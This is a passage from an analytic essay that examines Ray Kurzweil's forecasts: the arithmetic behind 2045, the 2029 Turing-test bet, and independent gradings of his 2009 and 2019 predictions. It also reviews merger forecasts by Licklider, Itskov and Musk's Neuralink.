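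This is the weakest step because more data does not necessarily bring a proportionate gain in understanding. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never measured the progress of understanding in years or compared it with that of hardware. The decade he allowed for software was a guess. He treated all of brain science as what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", work that takes effort but no new insights.

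### The arithmetic of 2045

The 2045 date comes from a short calculation in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He multiplied ten billion people by 10¹⁶ calculations per second for each brain, which gives 10²⁶ calculations per second for all of humanity. He then compared this total with the computing power that the world would manufacture in a single year.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ |
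| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Calculations per second made that year | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ |
| Multiple of all human brains | 1 to 1,000 | 1 billion |

A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the multiplication is right. The higher figures for the early 2030s include the specialized chips and idle machines. Kurzweil did not date the singularity to that period because he did not yet expect a "profound expansion of our intelligence". He thought a billionfold excess would bring one, so he set the date at 2045.

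Kurzweil gave no reason for choosing a billion. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough, and suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which something drastic should already have happened. It also notes that he compares one year's production of computers with the whole stock of human brains, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

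The price assumption is a bigger problem. To get from 10¹⁷ or 10²⁰ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045, the computing power that $1,000 buys would have to double every five to eight months. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Kurzweil gives 2050 as the date when $1,000 of computing will outdo all human brains. *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) now gives the doubling time as about sixteen months. At that pace, getting to 10²⁶ would take about 27 years from 10²⁰, ending in the late 2050s, or 40 years from 10¹⁷. Kurzweil nevertheless writes in the book that the world has "kept on schedule" for 2045.

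### What is supposed to happen in 2045

Merger was already central to Kurzweil's 2005 book, but he calculated the date of the singularity from machine computing capacity alone. The world could build enough computers to perform 10³⁵ calculations a second without connecting anyone to them. In the 2024 book, the singularity is the merger itself. Kurzweil predicts that people will extend their brains with artificial neurons that run on remote computers, and that by 2045 this will have enlarged their minds "many millions-fold".

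A million is a thousand times smaller than a billion, and counting individuals instead of the whole species does not explain the difference, because ten billion people sharing the 10³⁵ equally would each have a billion times the capacity of one brain. Kurzweil has also kept the larger number. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045.

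For a millionfold excess, $1,000 has to buy only 10²³. If the amount it buys starts at his most generous figure for the early 2030s and doubles every sixteen months, it reaches that level in about 2045. The match with his date may be a coincidence, but it shows how easily a lower threshold can make up for a slower trend. Kurzweil has kept the year while changing both the event and its predicted size. *The Prophet*, the New Republic's review of the 2024 book, calls his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

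Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines through nanobots in the bloodstream. In 2001 he predicted that these robots, the size of blood cells or smaller, would be practical by 2030. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from the inside, which would help to supply the software for AI. In Fortune's 2013 interview *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, he said they would also serve as "gateways to the cloud", and that the average person would have such a connection in the 2030s. In the 2024 book, he still expects the outer layers of the brain to connect to the cloud in the 2030s. The artificial part of a person's mind would soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and the expansion would continue to 2045.

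This date also fits a trend. Kurzweil reported in 2001 that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a machine one millimeter wide in 2000 would be about six thousandths of a millimeter wide in 2030, roughly the size of a red blood cell. But the best-documented shrinking was on flat pieces of silicon. A nanobot in the brain would also need a power source, a way to exchange signals with neurons, a radio link and a way to avoid causing a stroke. Doctors would then have to test it in people, which would take years even if computing became much cheaper.

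No one has yet connected a person's brain to a computer this way. The brain–computer interfaces that patients use today pick up signals through electrodes, which surgeons usually implant. Kurzweil grants that many technical challenges remain. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested several definitions of the singularity against the state of AI in July 2026, including Kurzweil's merger through brain–computer interfaces. He concluded that none had been met.

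Kurzweil answers that superhuman AI will help with the engineering. That is a reasonable hope, but it makes the second date depend on the first. It also leaves very little time, because an AI that arrived in 2029 would have to help invent, test and distribute the devices within about a decade.

### Software, physical limits and demand

The oldest complaint about Kurzweil's method is that a fast computer is useless without the right program. He has always agreed, and wrote in 2001 that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". His critics disagree with him about how quickly the software will come. Some, such as Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, denied that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially.

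The critics have been right about brain science so far. Developers built today's AI without scanning a brain and copying what it does. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil had also mentioned the possibility of training large neural networks to understand language and then having computers read "all of the world's literature". AI companies now train language models in a similar way, though at the time Kurzweil found copying the brain more compelling.

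Hardware also mattered more than the complaint suggests. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls that the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt told him in 1964 that stacking many layers of artificial neurons would overcome the limits of a single layer. Researchers could make little use of this until computing became cheap enough, and between 1969 and 2016 the computing power a dollar bought increased about 2.8 billion-fold. Models have since improved quickly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how they went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours in 2026.

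Kurzweil may turn out to be right about 2029 for partly the wrong reasons. His hardware milestone, a brain's worth of computing for $1,000, is probably late. By his own account, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. For $1,000 to buy a brain's worth by now, a $1,000 computer in 2005 would have had to do nearly 10¹² calculations a second, but he had credited personal computers with "more than 10⁹". The delay hardly mattered, because AI companies train and run their models in data centers that cost vastly more than $1,000. What happened supports his general view that cheap computing leads to AI much more than it supports the steps in his argument.

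A second objection is that exponential trends end, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil replies that each technology levels off but another then replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. He expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. He also argues that the laws of physics leave plenty of room for growth, because he calculates that a kilogram of matter could in principle do 10⁴² calculations a second without producing much heat.

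The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed the 2005 book when it came out and noted that the chip industry's plans covered perhaps another hundredfold increase in computing power (reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin, 2026). The gain since then has been 11,200-fold, which clearly favors Kurzweil, but the curve he fitted in 2001 implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. Computing kept getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate, and the acceleration that gave the law its name did not continue. The steady rate was enough to bring AI this far, but the 2045 calculation requires a faster one.

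Acceleration could still come from AI improving AI, the feedback that Kurzweil's law describes. The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. Noahpinion describes a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, that found progress inside Anthropic had sped up in late 2025. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reply that each further unit of progress takes more resources than the last, and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

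Quiggin's own objection is about demand. Suppose the price of computing halves. If people then buy exactly twice as much, their total spending stays the same, and the elasticity of demand is one. If they buy more than twice as much, computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, and computing ends up almost free and not very important. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2005) argued that, with prices falling so fast, growth could continue at its usual 3 percent or so only if the elasticity stayed very close to one. If it were slightly higher, more and more industries would start to improve at the speed of computers, as communications did around 1990, when its rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent. If it were slightly lower, the rest of the economy would carry on much as before.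 Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above one.

Kurzweil's arithmetic for 2045 assumes that demand for computing has a price elasticity of one, because he holds yearly spending at a trillion dollars from 2030 to the mid-2040s while the price falls by a factor of up to a billion. If the elasticity were one half, a billionfold fall in price would raise the amount people bought by a factor of only about 30,000. The world would still make far more computing power than all human brains have, but nowhere near a billion times more.

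The economic record so far favors Quiggin. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that US growth stayed on its usual trend from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil concedes in his 2024 book that the lack of faster productivity growth puzzles him.

In November 2026 Quiggin applied the argument to the data-center boom, asking in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) whether demand for AI will grow fast enough to repay the companies building the centers. He grants that superintelligent agents would take over the economy. But he finds it somewhat more plausible that AI will transform coding, mathematics and a few other fields and leave the rest unchanged, in which case the companies will lose most of the money they have invested.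 He adds that nobody can tell for sure. This outcome would make the 2045 date much less likely, but it would not affect the 2029 date, since a machine can match people at cognitive tasks whether or not its maker turns a profit. The argument about demand is also partly an argument about capability, because a machine that could do nearly any job would have far more buyers than one that only wrote code.

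### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil has also broadened his prediction for 2029. In 1999 and 2005 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, which he took as proof of human-level intelligence. He now argues that a machine able to pass would have to hide its superiority, since an instant answer to a hard sum would give it away, and that at this level AI will "go far beyond the best humans in most fields". *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a still broader version, in which AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which would include physical work such as plumbing that a text conversation can't test.

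Kurzweil has a bet on the narrow version of his prediction. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes are $20,000 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

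*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. Each bettor chooses one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee appoints three judges and three human contestants whom the judges do not know. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each of the three people and the computer, for a total of 24 hours of conversation. The contestants may invent life stories. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

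The second condition is so strict that even a perfect imitation of a person could fail it. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people, its rank would be a matter of luck, and it would finish in the top half of the four about half the time, or a little more often because ties count in its favor. But three judges are a small sample, so a computer with only a 36 percent chance of fooling each of them would still fool two or more about three times in ten. Each session must include at least three such trials, which should reduce the role of luck, but the rules include no method for combining the results.

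The recent experiments in which language models passed used much easier conditions than the bet requires. Conversations in the UC San Diego study lasted fifteen minutes at most, while the bet's judges would have at least two hours. A machine can get through five minutes with small talk and a convincing manner, but over two hours it has to stay consistent, remember what it said, and cope with a judge who tries one trap after another. That study and the Finnish one are good evidence that machines can pass a short test, roughly the kind Turing described, but neither followed the bet's rules.

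In 2014, contest organizers announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil found the chatbot unconvincing and posted a transcript of his own conversation with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, he did not claim that the result settled the bet, and he expected a long period of dubious claims.

He or any other committee member can call for a session before 2029 if they raise the money for it, but the foundation need not hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. The bet was still open in October 2025, when forecasters answering the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave a computer an 85 percent chance of passing in time. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil stood by 2029 and wrote that other people's forecast dates had become so much earlier that he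 was now "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

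## Grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

People who trust Kurzweil's date of 2029 often cite his record. The usual figure, 86 percent accuracy, comes from Kurzweil's own grading of 147 predictions, all about 2009. *Machines of Loving Grace* attributes the figure to him and adds that some independent estimates are much lower. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, cited it early in 2026 in the newsletter *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, where he promoted an event with Kurzweil and argued that AGI was on track to arrive in three years. Greek Reporter stated as fact that 86 percent of Kurzweil's 147 predictions had been correct, in the same sentence as his claim that people will achieve immortality by 2030.

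### Where the 86 percent comes from

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, for a success rate of 86 percent. These results don't test his dates for human-level AI and the singularity, which were still 19 and 35 years away.

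Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not yet come true but probably would within a year or a few years. Twelve of the predictions he counted as correct therefore still depended on forecasts. He applied this reasoning to his prediction that a top supercomputer would do 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2009, because IBM was building one for 2012. If the twelve are not counted as correct, his score is 78 percent.

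He justifies the category with a film he made, in which an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Mitchell Kapor would win their bet in that scenario, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would have been right, since Kapor thinks he is off by centuries, not four years. This is a fair answer to Kapor, but it fits poorly with Kurzweil's own reason for making forecasts. He began tracking technology because he had noticed that most inventions fail through bad timing, and he uses his trends to decide when to start projects. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) that anyone who had planned a business around Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or live speech translation could have been in trouble.

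Kurzweil had given himself a higher score earlier the same year. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the 2009 predictions that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a score of 94 percent. By October he was counting 147 predictions in the same book, and his score had dropped eight points. Dividing the text differently could change the percentage even if he had not changed his mind about any prediction.

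Kurzweil also accused his critics of selection bias, and he had a point. Picking out the seven worst of 108 predictions shows very little about the other 101. A fair test requires someone other than Kurzweil to grade all the predictions or a random sample of them.

### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, who had analyzed the database of AI predictions with Sotala, tried to provide one. He first graded ten randomly chosen predictions for 2009 himself and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. To avoid relying on one person's judgment, he then recruited volunteers from the blog Less Wrong and a Reddit forum about the future. Armstrong (2013) published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* and described the method in a companion post with the same title.

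Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements. He gave each volunteer the full list in a different random order, so that nobody could pick out the easy or the absurd ones. Eighteen people signed up, and nine sent in a total of 531 ratings. One rated all 172 statements and another only ten. Each rating was true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

Under his instructions, a statement counted as true if it came true in the United States by 2011, two years late. But the volunteers had to read vague terms such as "routinely" as they would have understood them in 1999, and give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt. They could not mark a statement down for being obvious.

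Malo Bourgon organized a second assessment on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points. The volunteers had almost the same instructions as the first assessors but could choose which statements to rate. They produced 204 ratings, so most statements got only one.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements that Kurzweil had made in the same book about 2019. Forty-six people signed up, and 34 of them returned a total of 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* (2020) gives the breakdown as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

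| Assessment | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The last row adds to 101 because of rounding.)

Armstrong concluded from the 2009 ratings that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". That seems right, although the exact percentages deserve little weight. One of the nine raters in the main group supplied almost a third of its ratings, but the result barely changed when Armstrong gave each rater equal weight. The twelve-point gap between the main group and the Youtopia volunteers is more worrying, because both rated the same book. Perhaps the volunteers were drawn to the statements that looked most wrong.

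All the volunteers also knew whose predictions they were judging. Readers who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that some volunteers might not have heard of the newest products, which would lower the score unfairly. The same readers thought Kurzweil might instead overestimate how advanced and widespread new technologies are.

Kurzweil's statements about 2019 did worst on virtual reality. He had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so good that a caller could seem to be in the room, and an artificial sense of touch that was "fully convincing". The two statements the volunteers rated highest were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political issue. The privacy statement also said that a database somewhere would record nearly everyone's every move, and that people would try to protect themselves with almost unbreakable encryption.

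Kurzweil's score for 2019 is lower partly because Armstrong dropped the two-year grace period. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told the volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019 and to ignore the pandemic that followed. With even one extra year, Kurzweil's prediction that most teaching would happen at a distance would have counted as correct, but only because the pandemic had closed schools.

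### Three predictions, three scores

Much of the gap between 86 percent and 42 percent comes from how the graders counted and how they interpreted a few common words. Three of the predictions for 2009 show this.

Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing hearing aids, music players worn on the sleeve and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. The jacket does not support the prediction, because gadgets carried in pockets are not embedded in clothing.

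Kurzweil also wrote that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. He concedes that nobody could buy one in June 2009. By December, several smartphone apps could do this, and one became the most popular iPhone app in Japan. He argues that "commonly used" does not mean ubiquitous.

Finally, he predicted that intelligent roads, which would do the driving, would be used mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. No such highways existed in 2009, but he was right about local roads.

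| Prediction for 2009 | Counted whole, must be in wide use | Split into claims, must be in wide use | Split into claims, need only exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in many shapes, commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Translating telephones in common use | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Intelligent highways, conventional local roads | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
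| Total | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A grader can therefore give Kurzweil 0, 40 or 80 percent without disputing any fact about 2009. These three aren't a fair sample of the book, and the scores resemble Armstrong's figure and Kurzweil's own only by coincidence. But graders face the same choices repeatedly in a list of this kind.

Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also hurt the forecaster's score. If four statements depend on one invention that never arrives, a grader who splits them records four misses instead of one. Virtual reality probably hurt Kurzweil's 2019 score this way. Splitting helps most when a bold claim comes with a safe one attached, which Rennie complains happens throughout the book. For example, he says no one would disagree with one of Kurzweil's sentences if it had ended after saying that computers now come in many sizes and shapes.

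It is harder to decide whether a product merely has to exist for a prediction to count as correct, because that depends on the prediction's wording. Kurzweil predicted that "there will be" displays that project images directly onto the eye. Some existed, including in the US Army, so on a literal reading he was right. But he defends other predictions by reading them loosely. He had said that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counts the printer on the desk, and he adds that chips with several processing cores will soon bring the total above twelve. Rennie finds it hard to reconcile Kurzweil's complaints about critics who read him too literally with defenses that depend on his exact wording.

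A loose reading can also count a prediction as fulfilled when it was already true at the time Kurzweil made it. In 2005 he told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010, absorbed into clothes and surroundings. Phones and tablets could count as fulfilling this, but, as Rennie points out, smartphones were already on sale in 2005, and some of the audience probably had one with them.

A sympathetic paraphrase can make a doubtful prediction look clearly correct. *Machines of Loving Grace* credits Kurzweil with foreseeing that drones would be commonplace in military conflicts by 2009, which they were. But Kurzweil wrote that unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare. He considers that true of Afghanistan, which is disputable because many soldiers fought there on foot.

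### Late or wrong

Kurzweil's defenders say he gets the direction right but sets the dates too early. The economist Arnold Kling checked this in 2017, in *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*. He found that most of the predictions for 2009 had come true, but only in the previous few years. Translating telephones were just emerging, and remote medicine was just starting to spread. He could think of only one thing that had arrived early, the Kindle reader. Some predictions still looked remote, above all that people would create most text by dictation. Kling expected about half of the predictions for 2019 to come true between 2025 and 2030, and the rest later.

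Armstrong had also heard the suggestion that the 2009 predictions were mostly correct by 2019, but he did not test it. His volunteers rated only the 2019 statements, so their 24 percent figure doesn't cover the 2009 predictions. He proposed grading the 2019 statements again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is always ten years early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expects. Under either theory, the 2009 predictions, made ten years ahead, would come true in 2019. But human-level AI, which Kurzweil predicted in 1999 for 2029, would arrive in 2039 under the first theory and 2059 under the second.

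Both theories need some caution, because the score on a list like this is almost certain to rise over time. Most of the predictions are that some technology will exist or be common, and once that is true it usually stays true. A forecaster who named a hundred plausible inventions without dates would also score better every decade.

Kling nevertheless thinks that Kurzweil did better than most people would have bet in 1999, and Armstrong says much the same. For predictions as specific as personal computers with no moving parts, even 30 percent correct is well above what guessing would give. But nobody knows what a good score would be, because the same people have not graded a list of 172 statements by another futurist of 1999. Ordinary readers could have provided a comparison if someone had asked them at the time which of Kurzweil's predictions they believed.

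Without such a comparison, it is hard to say which hits were impressive. Rennie thinks the best known one was not. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that society would use networked portable computers for everyday tasks. But France had been giving terminals to telephone subscribers since 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Rennie's evidence predates the prediction, so he mostly avoids the hindsight critics often show when they call a successful prediction obvious.

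He shows that the idea was not original, but this does not mean it was an easy prediction to make. The 1987 newspaper article he takes the French figures from also reported that the electronic society had "proved illusory" in the United States. Both views were in circulation, and Kurzweil chose the correct one, which is a large part of a forecaster's job.

### From consumer gadgets to AGI

Timing is the weakest part of Kurzweil's record. Kurzweil, in defending his near misses, and Kling, in a friendlier review, both concede that many things came later than Kurzweil had predicted. Diamandis, however, writes that he takes the 2029 date seriously because Kurzweil has "been right about when things would happen".

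Even if the 86 percent were accurate, it would not mean that AGI has an 86 percent chance of arriving by 2029. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions, so we cannot check his calibration. His list mixes near certainties with long shots, and he could have raised his score by adding more near certainties. Many of the predictions are also correlated. If computing becomes cheaper, then laptops get lighter, memory chips replace disks and music players shrink, so one correct judgment about a trend counts as several correct predictions.

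The pattern of hits and misses is more informative than the total. In a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* written about 2020, a reader said that Kurzweil tended to overestimate how much hardware and biology would change and did much better on software. He had predicted computer chips made of carbon nanotubes for 2019, and they were not close to arriving. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had arrived, mostly in the last few years before the deadline, though the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect them. Human-level AI is a software prediction, so this pattern somewhat supports Kurzweil's date of 2029, but it counts against his prediction of nanobots.

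Someone who in 2005 had only Kurzweil's record to go on might sensibly have added a decade or more to his 2029 date for human-level AI. By late 2026, what AI systems do is much better evidence about that date, and the average delay in his predictions about gadgets such as computerized jewelry adds very little.

Many of the misses also had less to do with what machines could do than with what people wanted. Kling found in 2017 that his phone recognized speech quite well, but he still typed his blog. Earbuds and augmented-reality eyewear were uncomfortable. He thought the technology for roads reserved for self-driving cars arguably existed, but that the public was not ready for them. Public reluctance would not stop a machine from passing a Turing test, which needs only a few judges and a keyboard. It is a much greater problem for Kurzweil's forecast that the average person will have a brain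 connected to the cloud in the 2030s, because people who rejected uncomfortable glasses would have to accept robots in their capillaries.

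## Dates for merging people with machines

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines well after AGI arrives, whereas one of the earliest forecasters expected people and computers to work together long before machines could think on their own.

### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that before long "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly". He meant a working partnership rather than implants. His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp's larva feeds inside the tree. The person would set the goals, ask the questions and judge the answers, while the computer tested hypotheses against data, ran simulations and drew the graphs.

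In 1957 Licklider kept a record of his working hours. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: looking things up, calculating and plotting. He once spent several hours putting six experiments into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. A computer could do such chores faster, but only if he could work with it as he would with a colleague. Computers of the time were too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. Licklider imagined a military commander who formulates a problem one day, spends the next with a programmer, and waits until the following week for a calculation that takes 47 seconds. The battle would be over long before he received the 20-foot printout.

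Licklider expected symbiosis to come before independent machine intelligence because it required less. The person would supply the flexibility that machines lacked, while engineers would have to let many users share a computer, organize its memory better, and improve programming languages and the equipment for entering and displaying information. He took his date for independent machine intelligence from an Air Force study group, which estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. He allowed five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

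The five years was the only interval Licklider estimated himself, and he introduced it with "say". Few people could work with a computer in this way by 1965. The period of partnership has now lasted about sixty years, which is four times his central figure but well within his range, which was wide enough to include almost any outcome. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) points out that the programs Licklider cited as signs of rapid progress in AI proved misleading.

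Licklider was still right that partnership between people and computers would come before machine intelligence, because the obstacles he listed to partnership were mostly what Armstrong and Sotala call grind, while machine intelligence needed insights whose timing nobody could predict. He also imagined that within 10 or 15 years "thinking centers" would combine libraries with computers and serve users over a network, which is recognizably the internet. In mathematics, the partnership may now be giving way to machines working alone, as he thought it eventually would.

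### Three programs with deadlines

Later forecasters meant a more physical merger, and some started organizations to bring it about. The Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 to move human minds into artificial bodies. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain–computer interfaces. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay on merging in 2017 and later co-founded the company Merge Labs.

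| Forecast | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Itskov: people remotely control robot bodies | 2020 | Partly met |
| Itskov: a living brain in a robot body | 2025 | Missed |
| Itskov: a human mind in a hologram | 2045 | Not yet due |
| Musk, 2017: a product for severe brain injuries | about 2021 | Missed; devices still in trials |
| Musk, 2017: usable by people with no disability | 2025 to 2027 | Neuralink now aims for one healthy person by 2030 |
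| Musk, 2019: approval for human trials | end of 2020 | May 2023 |
| Musk, November 2022: a device in a person | about May 2023 | January 2024 |
| Altman, 2017: other people's guesses | 2025 to 2075 | Depends on what counts as merging |

ABC News's *Human Immortality in 33 Years Claims Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative* (2012) describes a plan that starts with remotely controlled robots, moves on to computer models of the brain and ends with holographic avatars. TweakTown gives dates for the early stages, including the transfer of a human brain into a robotic skeleton by 2025. These dates were targets set by a man who was raising money for the work. Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012) reports that in 2012 Itskov wrote to the 1,266 people on the *Forbes* list of billionaires, urging them to fund the science and offering them immortality.

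Whether Itskov met his first deadline depends on the wording. If controlling a robot with a joystick counts, engineers could already do that when he set the deadline. Control by thought is harder. In 2016 Nathan Copeland, who is paralyzed, used a brain implant to move a robotic arm and bump fists with President Obama, according to Good Morning America, but controlling an arm is still far from controlling a whole body. No surgeon has achieved the second stage, which would require keeping the brain alive in a robotic surrogate, according to Fortune's *This is what the world will look like in 2045* (2013). Itskov was 31 in 2012, so he would be about 64 at his final deadline. That fits Kelly's law about dates within the forecaster's lifetime, but the fit proves as little here as it did for the other forecasters.

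Musk, who had a company with a device to test, gave his dates in 2017 in remarks quoted by Futurism's *Here’s Everything You Need to Know about Elon Musk’s Human/AI Brain Merge*. He expected to bring a product for severe brain injuries to market in about four years, and thought people with no disability could use the technology in "8 to 10 years". Fortune (2017) reported conditions that headlines tended to omit. Much would depend on regulators and on how well the devices worked in disabled patients. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* responded that "it's not going to happen".

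Human trials of Neuralink's brain implant came first, and Elon Musk repeatedly predicted when they would begin. *Factbox-Elon Musk's missed deadlines for FDA approval of Neuralink brain-chip trials*, by the Reuters reporter Rachael Levy (2023), lists his statements. In July 2019 he was aiming for approval by the end of 2020. In February 2021 he thought trials might begin that year "if things go well". In April 2022 he hoped, "aspirationally", for a first implant that year, although Neuralink staff told Reuters that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already rejected the company's application. That November he expected a device in a person within six months. Neuralink announced the FDA's clearance in May 2023, according to Built In's *What Is Neuralink*, and its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received an implant on January 28, 2024.

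Musk shortened his stated wait as the event approached, from about 17 months to 6, unlike the forecaster for whom AI is always twenty years away. But each time the actual wait was between two and three and a half times as long. Tripling his figures would have given a date within about half a year of the correct one on all four occasions. Such a rule is easy to find afterward, though, and "aspirationally" is a fair warning that a date is a hope rather than a median estimate.

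Musk's forecasts of patient numbers have been closer lately. In August 2024 he hoped Neuralink would have ten patients by the end of that year, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, and it finished with three. In January 2025 he hoped to add 20 to 30 during the year, as Fast Company Middle East's *Elon Musk announces a third patient has received a Neuralink brain implant* reports. By late January 2026 the company had added 18. Seven of them had surgery at one London hospital between October and December, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

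The date for healthy people has slipped further, and the forecast has become more modest. Musk forecast general use by people with no disability by spring 2027 at the latest. In 2025 Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, said only that someone "otherwise healthy" would get an implant in about three to four years, which a single volunteer would satisfy. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* (2026) gives the company's aim as 2030.

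### From moving a cursor to sharing a mind

In late November 2026, Neuralink reported more than 30 participants. It had just received FDA permission for its first pivotal trial, the kind of study a company uses to seek approval to sell a product. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) describes a device that sits in the skull, with flexible electrodes that a robot inserts into the brain. Software translates brain activity associated with movement into computer commands.

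Brain implants greatly help people who cannot move. Patients use them to play video games, send messages and work robotic arms, and one has fed himself with such an arm. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), using Neuralink's published figures, reports that several patients have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that one exceeded it in his first week. Participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. But a healthy person would gain little from an operation that let her do roughly what her hands already do.

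A merged mind would require much more. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, an explainer written with Musk's cooperation, distinguishes four levels of access to the cloud, which its author worked out with the writer Ramez Naam:

1. A person asks for a fact in thought, and the answer appears as text in her mind's eye.
2. She asks and, a second later, simply knows the fact, as if she had remembered it.
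3. She knows it the moment she wants it and cannot tell whether it came from the cloud or from her own brain.
4. She understands whatever she likes in depth, as if she had actually read *Moby Dick* and formed opinions about it.

Naam thinks all four levels are possible, but that the fourth will take a very long time, if it happens at all. Neuralink patients who control a cursor have not reached the first level, because they still read the answer on a screen. Only the third and fourth levels come close to a brain and a computer thinking as one system. Neuralink also plans an implant called Blindsight, which would send images into the visual cortex of blind people, and expects a first patient by the end of 2026. The implant would move information into the brain, as these levels require, but it would provide images rather than knowledge of facts.

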